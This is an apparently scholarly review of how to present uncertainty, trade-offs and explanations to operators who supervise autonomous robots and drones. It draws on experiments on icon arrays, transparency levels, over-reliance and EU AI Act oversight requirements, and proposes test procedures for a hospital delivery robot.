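An icon array shows a probability as a grid of icons, such as 100 deliveries with the 3 affected ones coloured. The array should include all 100, because showing only the 3 affected icons makes the risk seem larger. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this effect as strong. Adding a full array to a number such as "3 in 100" doesn't change how large the risk seems, but it may help people see which of two risks is larger. Risks are also easier to compare when the coloured icons are grouped together than when they are scattered.

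Numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, varies widely, and icon arrays are often recommended for people who have little of it. *Beyond Fracture Probability* cites evidence that adding icon arrays to numbers improves understanding even among people with very low numeracy. Ancker and colleagues' broader review found mixed results on whether the arrays help people find or remember a probability, so it would be safer to show the array alongside the number than to replace the number with it.

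Delivery times need a different picture because they can take many values. A quantile dotplot represents a distribution with a fixed number of equally likely dots, often 20. Middle's plot would have 16 dots at 6 minutes and 4 dots at 16 minutes, and Steady's would have all 20 at 8.5 minutes. To find the chance of missing a 10-minute limit, the operator counts the dots beyond it. According to *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), people estimated probabilities more accurately from dotplots than from density plots, which show the same distribution as a smooth curve. But people need to learn to read them. In a pilot study for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants were unfamiliar with dotplots and found them fuzzier than density plots. A second group, who were given an explanation first, found them more concrete.

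Reading a probability well doesn't guarantee a good decision. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, had people on Mechanical Turk play a fantasy sports game. Charts showed how many points a team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the team would do better with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million of game money for a better chance at a $3.17 million prize. Each participant saw one of four displays:

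- an interval containing 95% of the outcomes
- a density plot
- a dotplot with 20 dots
- an animation that showed one possible outcome after another

Dotplots led to the least biased estimates but not the least biased decisions. Most participants said they judged by the distance between the two distributions, whatever their spread. Marking the averages on the charts hardly affected the estimates and in most cases made the decisions slightly worse. For the hospital, marking the averages at 8 and 8.5 minutes could therefore make decisions worse, because it draws attention to the one respect in which Middle is better.

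Animations are meant to give people a feel for chance by letting them experience it. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found 181 studies of graphics for health risks, of which 24 used animation or interaction. Overall, they found no strong evidence that animated or interactive graphics work better than still pictures. In one of the studies, people did worse with animated icon arrays and liked them less.

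Rare events are especially hard to show in animations. Kale and colleagues' version showed 20 outcomes in 8 seconds. If an animation showed 20 random runs of Middle, which has a 3% risk of collision per delivery, there would be a 54% chance of seeing no collision, the same as for an operator watching 20 real deliveries. A 20-dot plot can't show a 3% risk accurately either, because each dot represents 5%.

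The hospital could therefore use a dotplot for delivery times and an icon array or plain counts for collisions. But the evidence comes mostly from people with time to think. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker's project excluded studies of professionals and studies outside health, and Kale and colleagues describe no time limit on decisions. An operator with ten seconds to approve a route may not count the dots.

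### Robots that predict their own success

A robot can use the same simulations to predict and report its own performance. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, paired 155 people on Mechanical Turk with simulated robots that had to cross a grid. Falling into a crater ended the task, and debris could push a robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants could let the robot drive, drive it themselves or abort the task. They started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each manual move.

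The robot planned with an MDP. Before a task, the software simulated its policy 100 times and compared the rewards above a threshold with those below it. It then reported one of five levels of confidence, from "very bad" to "very good", in a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". (The printed formula must contain an error, because with the threshold of zero that the researchers used, it can never produce the two lowest levels.)

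Teams failed significantly less often with these reports than with none, though people also aborted more tasks. People drove more themselves when the robot reported low confidence and let it drive more when it reported high confidence. The reports didn't significantly raise people's stated trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25). Good driving by the robot had a much larger effect, raising trust by about one standard deviation.

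Some of the robots chose their reports at random, and participants tended to follow those too. A confidence report can therefore improve decisions if it is accurate and worsen them if it isn't, and people who have only the report can't easily tell whether it is accurate.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes similar experiments with a simulated delivery robot. Supervisors completed more deliveries and had slightly higher trust when they saw reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the planner's solution. The paper interprets the small increase in trust as a sign that people had adjusted their trust to the robot's real ability, but it could equally mean that the reports had little effect on trust. Supervisors' results depended on how many deliveries they completed, so this task is closer to work under time pressure than the chart experiments are. For AI predictions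 more generally, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports that people can make better decisions when they see how uncertain the system is.

However, a single level of confidence explains a trade-off poorly. It depends on a total reward, so "good confidence" doesn't tell the operator whether the robot might be late or might hit someone. For Middle, the hospital would need at least two statements: out of 100 deliveries, 80 are expected to arrive within 10 minutes, and 97 are expected to avoid a collision.

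### Chance in the world and doubt about the model

All these figures depend on the planner's model being right. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) lists three kinds of uncertainty from the literature. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world, such as whether a trolley rolls into the robot's path. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and shrinks as data accumulates. Ontological uncertainty concerns whether the model represents reality properly.

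Suppose the software simulates 100,000 deliveries by Middle and reports a collision risk between 2.9% and 3.1%. But building work has blocked another corridor, so the passage beyond the lifts is now crowded on every run and the real risk is 9%. More simulations would narrow the range around the wrong number. The range shows only how accurately the software has estimated the risk in its model, but an operator could easily think it shows the risk in the hospital.

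Suppose the 3% comes from the hospital's own records, which show 6 collisions in 200 deliveries. Those records are compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.4%. At the hospital's weights, Middle beats Long only if Middle's risk is below 4%, so the hospital doesn't have enough data to be sure the planner's choice is right. If the whole range were below 4%, the operator could ignore the uncertainty.

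Ranges can also mislead, because some describe an average and others describe individual outcomes. After 400 runs, the hospital would have a confidence interval of about 7.6 to 8.4 minutes for Middle's average delivery time, but each delivery takes either 6 or 16 minutes. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* cites a study in which confidence intervals misled people more than prediction intervals, which show where individual outcomes fall.

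The width of a prediction interval also affects people's decisions. Fygenson and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people decided more cautiously with a 95% interval than with a 50% one, perhaps because they only checked whether the interval crossed the danger line. For Middle, the middle 50% of runs all take 6 minutes, which looks safe against a 10-minute limit, but the 95% interval extends from 6 to 16 minutes and looks unsafe.

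In three experiments by Fygenson and colleagues, 923 people without special training played the operator of an electricity grid. They saw a forecast of wind speed with its range and decided whether to switch off a circuit before the wind could start a fire. A correct decision earned 5 cents, switching off cost 2 cents, and leaving the circuit on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents, so switching off earned more on average once the chance of dangerous wind exceeded 35%. Some forecasts also showed how confident the forecasters were, using words, icons or the colour, transparency or blur of the chart.

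These statements of confidence changed people's decisions, and several of the visual forms had similar effects. But the experiments don't show that the decisions improved. Outcomes matched the forecast percentages (dangerous wind occurred on 25% of the trials that showed a 25% chance), so the forecasters' confidence added no information about the bonus. The task also had no stated time limit, although real grid operators often have to decide quickly.

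In Conlon and colleagues' experiment, some robots made a random move half the time, but the simulations behind the "informed" reports seem to have modeled every robot as following its plan. If so, even some of the informed reports overstated how well the robot would do. Reports from a hospital robot with a faulty wheel would have the same problem unless somebody updated the robot's model.

### Rewriting "expected collisions 0.03"

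A planner's raw output for Middle might read "expected collisions 0.03". A better version would use the same denominator for both routes, give the good outcome as well as the bad one, and avoid decimals. One large study in Ancker and colleagues' review found that people remember percentages less well with each extra decimal place. The weekly totals and the sentence about the building rest on the arithmetic above more than on experiments, and nobody has tested the whole text on operators:

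> Out of 100 deliveries by Middle, I expect to hit something on about 3 and complete the other 97 without a collision. By Long, I expect to hit something on about 1 and complete the other 99. At 40 deliveries a day, that means about 8 collisions a week by Middle and 3 by Long. My figure for Middle comes from only 200 past deliveries, so the real number could be anywhere from 1 to 6 in 100. My figure will be too low if the passage beyond the lifts is busier now than it was then.

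## Fitting explanations into live supervision

The rewritten report on Middle and Long has just under 100 words and takes about 25 seconds to read. That is manageable for one robot. Suppose the hospital buys nine more, and one operator has to approve every delivery by all ten. With 40 deliveries per robot over a ten-hour day, a new plan arrives every 90 seconds on average, and reading the reports takes about 17 minutes of every hour. Plans won't arrive evenly. Two may come at once while a third robot is stuck at the lifts and someone from a ward is on the phone.

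An operator in this position has to notice which robot needs attention, work out what is happening to it and decide before the situation changes. All of this gets harder as the number of vehicles grows. *FleetScape* (2026) reports a test of a tabletop display for supervising drones, in which participants answered questions about the state of their fleet. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Drones | Noticing their state | Understanding it | Predicting what comes next | Waypoints covered per drone |
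|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 32.1 |

Ten drones covered nearly twice as much ground as five, so a manager who looked only at output would have missed the loss of awareness.

Software that suggests what to do next may help operators, but it also gives them more to read. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators estimated that they could manage 7.5 drones with such advice and 6.8 without it. The software needed a few seconds to update its list of suggestions.

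### What, why and what next

The situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which dates from 2014, is the most widely used guide to what an operator needs in these conditions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes the model's three levels, which correspond to noticing, understanding and predicting, the three things measured in the drone test.

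| Level | What the operator learns | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goal and plan | Taking Middle to the ward, now at the lifts |
| 2 | Its reasons, including constraints and trade-offs | Long is safer but takes four minutes longer |
| 3 | Its predictions and their uncertainty | 80 of 100 such deliveries arrive within 10 minutes; the collision estimate comes from only 200 runs |

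The model's developers suggest that, when time is short, a display could leave out the level that gives the reasons, since the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review of the field, points out that nobody had tested this.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also want information to flow from the operator to the planner, so that an operator who knows a constraint no longer matters can tell the planner to ignore it. In the hospital, the operator might report that the porters have cleared the passage.

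The model is more useful for deciding what kinds of information to show than how much. Most experiments add its levels cumulatively, so a "more transparent" display also contains more information, and a poor result could come from either the kind of information added or the clutter.

### Choosing between a recommendation and a backup

The best-known test comes from IMPACT, a US defence project on managing teams of air, ground and sea vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had students direct such a team in a simulation. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of the eight missions at each level, the backup was better because of outside information such as intelligence reports.

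| Display | Accepted a good recommendation | Wrongly rejected a good one | Rejected a bad one | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 24% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 13% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons, predictions and uncertainty | 89% | 11% | 81% | 86% |

(Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the simplest one. The rest follows by arithmetic, reading those gains as percentage points.)

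A participant who accepted every recommendation would have been right in five of the eight missions (62.5%). With the plan alone, participants did only slightly better. Reasons helped them judge both good and bad recommendations. The last step hardly changed how often they accepted good recommendations but made them much better at rejecting bad ones. Neither decision time nor reported workload differed significantly between the displays.

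The fullest display added both predictions and uncertainty, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated the two. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that participants again performed best with everything on the screen and workload again didn't rise. But this time decisions took significantly longer. Bhaskara adds that participants rated the version with uncertainty lowest for usability, although the early report of the study didn't give full statistics.

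For the hospital, this is encouraging evidence for showing reasons and uncertainty at the moment of approval, with two cautions. The supporting information in Mercado and colleagues' study was always accurate, whereas a robot with an outdated map would give confident reasons for a bad route. The recommendation was also wrong more than a third of the time, so people had good reason to check it. An operator whose robot is wrong once a month may stop checking, regardless of what the screen shows.

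### When another line makes things worse

Other experiments found that extra information had no effect or did harm. In two of them, participants guided a convoy while watching for threats and answering messages. A program called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong. One group saw only the suggestions. A second group also saw the reason for each one, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw the suggestions, the reasons, and how long ago each reason had been reported, such as one hour.

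In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but not about the new one. Those who saw the reason for a suggestion accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the suggestion. Adding the age of the report cancelled this benefit. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suspect that the extra figure was too ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog, for example, might mean that the fog has cleared or that it has spread. "Passage crowded, reported 40 minutes ago" would be ambiguous to a hospital operator in the same way.

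In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Giving reasons no longer helped participants overall, and those who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when shown reasons. This fits the suspicion that much of the benefit in Sukkerd and colleagues' study came from seeing the alternatives, and less from the sentences about them.

Displaying uncertainty doesn't always help either. In an experiment with a robotic mule that carries soldiers' supplies, participants understood and predicted the robot's behaviour better when the display included its expected outcomes, but adding uncertainty brought no further gain. These participants only monitored the robot, while those in the IMPACT studies had to choose between two plans. Uncertainty may be worth displaying mainly when it affects a choice the operator has to make.

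Bhaskara reviewed five sets of studies, including most of these, and found no consistent answer to how much an operator should see. Showing operators the system's reasons usually improved performance, but further detail sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In one route-planning task, people who also saw predictions used more fuel than people who saw only the reasons. Workload didn't change in any of the three studies that measured it, but Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite another experiment, on classifying targets, in which more transparency improved accuracy but slowed decisions and raised workload.

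### Plotting routes side by side

If operators need to see alternatives, the layout has to let them compare the options quickly. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020) tested two displays for US Army crews who supervise a robotic vehicle. The participants were ten civilian staff.

The first display draws the vehicle's whole route instead of a straight line to its destination. When participants drew the path they expected the vehicle to take, seeing the full route cut their average error by 83%. An improvement was almost inevitable, since they only had to trace the route on the screen. But their large errors without it show that operators can tell little about a vehicle's path from its destination alone.

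The second display, called the Comparator, plots each route as a point on several scales, such as fuel use, radio signal and avoidance of bombs, with better values higher up. Participants looked at one route at a time and judged which threats, if any, the planner had tried to avoid. With the display, nine of the ten participants improved, and scores rose by about 16% on average, below the project's target of 25%. Everyone completed 44 trials without the display and then the same 44 with it, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

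Participants found the scales hard to understand, because each showed a route's value relative to the shortest route. Perelman and colleagues replaced them with the formula

$$f(x) = \left(2 - \frac{x}{\min(x)}\right) + \left|\min\left(2 - \frac{x}{\min(x)}\right)\right|,$$

where $x$ is a route's cost on one criterion and each minimum is taken over all the routes. Applied to the hospital, it gives:

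| Policy | Time | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.4 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 5 |
| Detour | 0.3 | 6 |
| Long | 0 | 7 |

The points for collisions are spread five times as far apart as the points for time, although the hospital weights the two ranges equally. The new version also shows an overall score. If that score is a plain sum, Long comes first with 7 and Middle third with 5.8, so an operator might conclude that the planner made a mistake. Private rooms can't be plotted because Long passes none, so the formula would divide by zero. Axes marked in minutes and in collisions per 100 deliveries would avoid these problems.

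A plot is still a good idea. Perelman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Behymer and colleagues in which people compared plans faster with a plot than with a table.

### Several drones explaining themselves at once

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studies what happens when two explanations arrive together. The drones in the study search for missing people and change their behaviour without operator approval, for instance by flying lower and slower in mist. In a pilot exercise with 26 students, 83% couldn't follow or check all the simultaneous events.

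The researchers then shortened the explanations. A label next to each drone on the map gave the event and the drone's response, such as flying lower in mist. A box with video frames and further details appeared only when the drone's confidence was below a threshold. In the main study, 78 crowd workers each watched one of five 90-second videos, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. When two events overlapped, 64% of the crowd workers who saw short explanations understood both, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed explanations. The groups were small and watched different videos, so this difference is only suggestive.

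The results are more worrying when a drone makes a mistake. In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Crowd workers answered only 23% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5% for a video in which the drone was right. Five of the seven experts also believed there was a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people too ready to believe the drones. But every video contained some form of explanation, so the study can't show what people would have believed without one.

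With one event, more than 80% of the crowd workers looked at the drone's video or said they wanted to, but with two events, only about 20% looked at both videos. If the drone gives details only when its confidence is low, it will give its shortest explanation when it is confidently wrong. Operators should therefore be able to see the evidence needed to catch the error, in this case the camera picture, at a glance even when the drone's confidence is high.

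### What drone traffic controllers look at

Zou and Borst (2026), at Delft University of Technology, studied which information people use when they supervise automatic routing of drones near an airport. Their paper, *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, distinguishes operational transparency, which covers what the system is doing and what will follow, from engineering transparency, which covers how its algorithm works. They asked air traffic controllers and drone experts about 20 pieces of information. The participants generally preferred operational information in normal operation, but engineering information became more valuable to them when the routing failed.

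Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, used a live simulation with time pressure to test survey answers about what people thought they would use. The most useful information was how close a drone and a crewed aircraft would come to each other. After a failure, operators typically wanted to know which constraints had changed and what the algorithm had tried. A picture of the paths it had explored could show them where there was probably still room to fly, which helped them find a route themselves.

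In an earlier experiment that gave people six levels of detail about an algorithm, understanding generally rose with the level of detail. But when the algorithm did something unexpected and the extra detail didn't clearly explain it, that detail could make people more confused.

Zou and Borst also describe a European project that offered air traffic controllers three displays. One showed only the proposed solution, one added a map of the paths considered, and one went through the solution step by step. The controllers preferred the first because they had little time. They thought the explanations would be useful in training, and wanted them hidden but available during real work.

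These preferences may not be a safe guide on their own. In the IMPACT experiment, people accepted nearly half of the bad recommendations when the display showed only the plan. A controller who has learned the system in training may need less explanation, but the project's survey of preferences doesn't show how well controllers catch errors with the plain display.

### A layered display for ten robots

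The hospital can reconcile these findings by separating monitoring from approval. While the robots are running normally, the operator needs very little information about each one. When a choice has to be made, the operator needs to see the chosen route and at least one serious alternative. All other information can be provided on request.

| When | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Always | Each robot's position, its full route on the map and its expected arrival |
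| When a plan needs approval | Middle: 8 minutes, 3 collisions in 100, one private room. Long: 12 minutes, 1 in 100, none |
| When a plan changes or the choice becomes close | What has changed, followed by the same comparison |
| On request | Direct and Detour, goal conflicts, the range of weights that favours Middle, and the records behind the 3% |
| After a failure | Which limits or corridors have changed and where the planner has already looked |

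The obvious measure of "close" in the third row is the difference between the two lowest total costs. Middle normally has a total cost of 12 and Long 13. If new data raise Middle's collision risk from 3% to 3.8%, its total becomes 12.8 and the difference shrinks to 0.2. A small error in the risk estimate or the weights could then reverse the choice, so the choice is worth a few seconds of the operator's time. If the risk rises to 9%, the robot switches to Long. The choice is no longer close, but the operator should still be told about the change because the ward will wait four minutes longer.

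If the software interrupted people whenever two routes had similar total costs, some interruptions would be pointless. The side-door route, for example, costs almost the same as Middle because the two are nearly identical, so nobody needs to stop work to choose between them. The software should interrupt only when the total costs are close and the outcomes differ by an amount the hospital cares about. Choosing that amount is the same problem as choosing how large an improvement to require of an alternative.

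The operator could also make most of these decisions in advance. Middle and Long tie when Middle's collision risk is 4%, so at the start of a shift, when there is time to read the explanation and think about it, the operator could approve the rule "Middle below 4%, Long above" and then deal only with exceptions. The 4% threshold would then depend on that one decision, so the operator should see the rule again whenever the weights or the map change.

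Explanations also have to be ready on time, and Zou found that recording everything a path planner explores can slow it down considerably. The recommended solution is to save only the necessary data during the search and build the picture afterwards. The screen should show what will happen if the operator doesn't answer. The robot might wait at the pharmacy, which delays the medicine, or set off after ten seconds, which treats the operator's silence as approval.

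Nobody has tested this display. The rule for interruptions is its least certain part, because the experiments above compared how much information was shown and not when it appeared.

### A chat window instead of a dashboard

Explanations in the "on request" row could be a set of panels or a conversation. In August 2026, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues compared the two in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. Their system uses drone data to classify possible cyberattacks. One group saw a dashboard showing why the system had raised an alert and what would have changed its classification. A second group could question a language model (Llama 3.1), which drew on the same analyses and answered in ordinary language. A third group saw only the classification.

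The researchers divided the 57 participants, who all had some experience with AI, evenly between the three groups. Each person checked the same 20 alerts, six of which the system got wrong, and gave an answer before and after using the interface. The researchers chose the alerts so that the system's stated confidence did not predict whether it was right.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
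| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the system's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

People rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard, at 4.10 against 3.90, but chat users gave up nearly all of their own correct answers when the system disagreed. They scored about the same as someone who agreed with every verdict, which would have earned 70%. Dashboard users did only a little better, and they too abandoned correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation.

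The difference between chat and dashboard is less certain than the difference between chat and no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues tested all three groups together and didn't report a direct comparison of the two interfaces. Their averages, 29% and 11%, differ by 18 percentage points, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, with 19 people per group, gives a 95% interval of about −7 to 43 points, which includes zero. Most of the reported test statistics also look several times too large for 57 people with these averages and spreads, perhaps because the analysis counted several observations per person.

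Even so, the pattern resembles Fouilhé and colleagues' result, in which people found a chat more helpful but didn't make better plans with it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people easily accept fluent answers without looking at the evidence, and they recommend making people pause and check. In the hospital, the software could ask the operator to choose between Middle and Long before showing the planner's choice. This would be reasonable for a new standing rule or a review after a collision, but too slow for every delivery. The experiment concerned checks after an incident, without time pressure, so it doesn't show how people would use a chat during live supervision.

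### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article doesn't mention trade-offs, but an operator probably can't interpret the choice of Middle correctly without knowing that Long exists. The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August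 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Leaseurope. Whether a delivery robot counts as high-risk depends on its function and on the product rules that cover it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the same amendment changes Regulation 2023/1230, the EU's machinery law, so a robot's manufacturer would have to check both laws.

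## Testing whether operators understand the trade-off

A provider who has to show that operators can interpret a robot's output could ask them whether they understand and trust it. Systems that explain their output tend to score well on such questionnaires. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust scores rose significantly whether the explanation used rules, pictures or ordinary language.

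Explanations with no content may raise trust too. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had 30 people use a prototype nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones, such as that the recommended meal would work best because the algorithm had calculated it. Trust ratings were similar for real and empty explanations, and mostly higher than for none. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four of the ten people in each group that saw explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

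*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a larger test in which some participants saw an explanation that a language model had written for a different case. People were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with a matching explanation and 45.8% with a mismatched one, and none of these differences was significant. Matching explanations raised confidence significantly, and mismatched ones raised it almost as much (p = 0.051).

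### A test procedure

The hospital therefore needs to test decisions as well as opinions. It could do so in five steps:

1. Fix the decision. The operator sees one proposed route and either approves it or picks another.
2. Give the operator a set of preferences, so that every plan has a right answer.
3. Include plans that don't fit those preferences, some obviously bad and some only slightly worse than the best.
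4. Assign operators at random to one of four displays: the plan's figures alone, the same figures with the alternatives in a plain table, the table with an explanation, or the table with an explanation that belongs to another plan.
5. Record decisions, confidence and time, and ask for opinions last.

Comparing the first two displays shows how much the alternatives help. Comparing the second and third shows whether the sentences add anything, which Sukkerd and colleagues' study did not settle. The fourth display shows whether operators respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence.

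Suppose an operator's assigned preferences set the cost of a collision at $200 and of each minute or private room at $1. Long is then the cheapest route, so the right answer is to reject Middle and pick Long, even if the robot takes Middle and hits nothing. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) explains why with the example of a weather forecast, where taking an umbrella can be the right choice even if it doesn't rain. The paper argues that researchers should score people against the best choice given the information they had, and should tell them beforehand how the scoring works. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice.

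By this standard, operators who see only Middle's figures may miss Long because the screen doesn't show its risk, so a low score in that group reflects missing information rather than poor judgement. The hospital should also record how much each mistake costs. Approving Middle costs this operator $1 more than the best route, while approving Direct costs $10 more.

### Why the mix of plans matters

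Suppose nine of every ten plans in the test fit the operator's preferences. An operator who approves every plan without looking scores 90% but catches none of the bad ones. An operator who examines the plans and judges both kinds correctly 84% of the time scores lower. If only half the plans fit, the first operator's score drops to 50% and the second's stays at 84%.

An even mix is fairer, but a single score still combines how well operators tell good plans from bad with how willing they are to approve. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for human oversight, and *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two experiments that used it to measure how well people catch an AI's errors. Let $h$ be the share of good plans that an operator approves and $f$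 the share of bad ones. Then

$$d' = z(h) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(h) + z(f)\big),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. Sensitivity, $d'$, is 0 for someone who approves good and bad plans equally often and about 2 for the conscientious operator. The second number, $c$, is negative for people who lean towards approving and positive for people who lean towards rejecting.

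Now suppose a new display makes operators more willing to approve but no better at telling plans apart:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved | 69% | 93% |
| Bad plans approved | 31% | 69% |
| Right overall, if nine plans in ten fit | 69% | 87% |
| Right overall, if half fit | 69% | 62% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1 | 1 |
| Leaning, $c$ | 0 | −1 |

Although operators behaved identically in both tests, their scores would improve greatly on one and decline on the other. The unchanged $d'$ shows that they learned nothing about the plans.

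The approval rates in Sukkerd and colleagues' study correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.3 without explanations and 1.9 with them, while $c$ stays close to −0.3. So their explanations did help people tell good plans from bad, and hardly changed how willing people were to approve. (This comes from the rates for a typical participant. Each person judged only three plans, too few to calculate a personal $d'$, and $z$ is infinite for anyone who approves all or none.)

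Leaning towards approval can be reasonable. If nine plans in ten fit and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a doubtful plan is probably a good one. If a bad plan could injure a patient and a wrong rejection wastes four minutes, the operator should be stricter. People may also check less carefully when bad plans are rare, so a test with an even mix of good and bad plans may overstate how many bad ones they would catch at work. The hospital could measure sensitivity with an even mix first, then run a longer test with a realistic mix. If one plan in twenty is bad, operators have to judge 200 plans in total to see ten bad ones.

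### Reliance, confidence and prediction

Approving a bad plan looks like over-reliance, but an operator who would have picked Middle anyway hasn't relied on the robot. To measure reliance, the test has to ask for the operator's own choice before showing the robot's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this approach. With the usual name for the fourth outcome added, the possibilities are:

| First choice | Robot's plan | Operator keeps own choice | Operator switches |
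|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

If the operator and the robot agree from the start, the case reveals nothing about reliance.

Counting how often operators side with the robot isn't enough either. Suppose an operator disagrees with the robot about 100 plans, and the robot is right about 70 of them. If the operator then sides with the robot on 70 plans picked at random, the count matches the number the robot is right about, but the operator will be right about only 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 plans on average. An operator who always gives in will be right about 70.

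Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, call this kind of shortfall discrimination loss, and distinguish it from the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely. They reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law school admission test and found that people's main problem was following the AI on the wrong questions. People also followed it too often, which the original researchers had suspected was keeping explanations from helping, but this lowered their performance very little.

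Confidence needs a scoring rule under which people do best by reporting how sure they really are. If a test paid people by Sukkerd and colleagues' score, which runs from −4 to 4, someone who is 60% sure would do best by claiming complete confidence. That earns 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 on average, compared with 0.2 for a rating of 1. The Brier score avoids this problem. The operator states a probability of being right, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Someone who is 60% sure then expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%. The hospital can also group answers by stated confidence and check whether, for example, about 80% of the "80% sure" answers were right.

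None of these measures shows whether operators understand the planner. To test that, evaluators can ask them to predict what the robot will do next. For example, if the passage beyond the lifts is crowded and Middle's risk is 9%, operators should predict that the robot won't take Middle, because Long then has the lower total cost. An operator with the assigned preferences above should predict that the robot will take Middle on an ordinary day, but should reject that route themselves. An operator who can do both has understood the planner's priorities and how they differ from their own.

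Finally, the test should record time and workload. An operator who gets a new plan every 90 seconds can't use a display that takes two minutes to read, even if it leads to accurate decisions.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Adding explanations to AI advice improves people's performance only slightly on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is genuine. People who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but explanations added only 0.09 to advice alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), enough to move an average person to about the 54th percentile. This added benefit was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation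 made no significant difference.

Some recent experiments suggest that explanations mainly raise acceptance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Accuracy didn't improve, and decisions took longer with persuasive explanations. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports that one type of explanation raised trust in the first of two studies on predictive policing, but didn't make that trust more appropriate.

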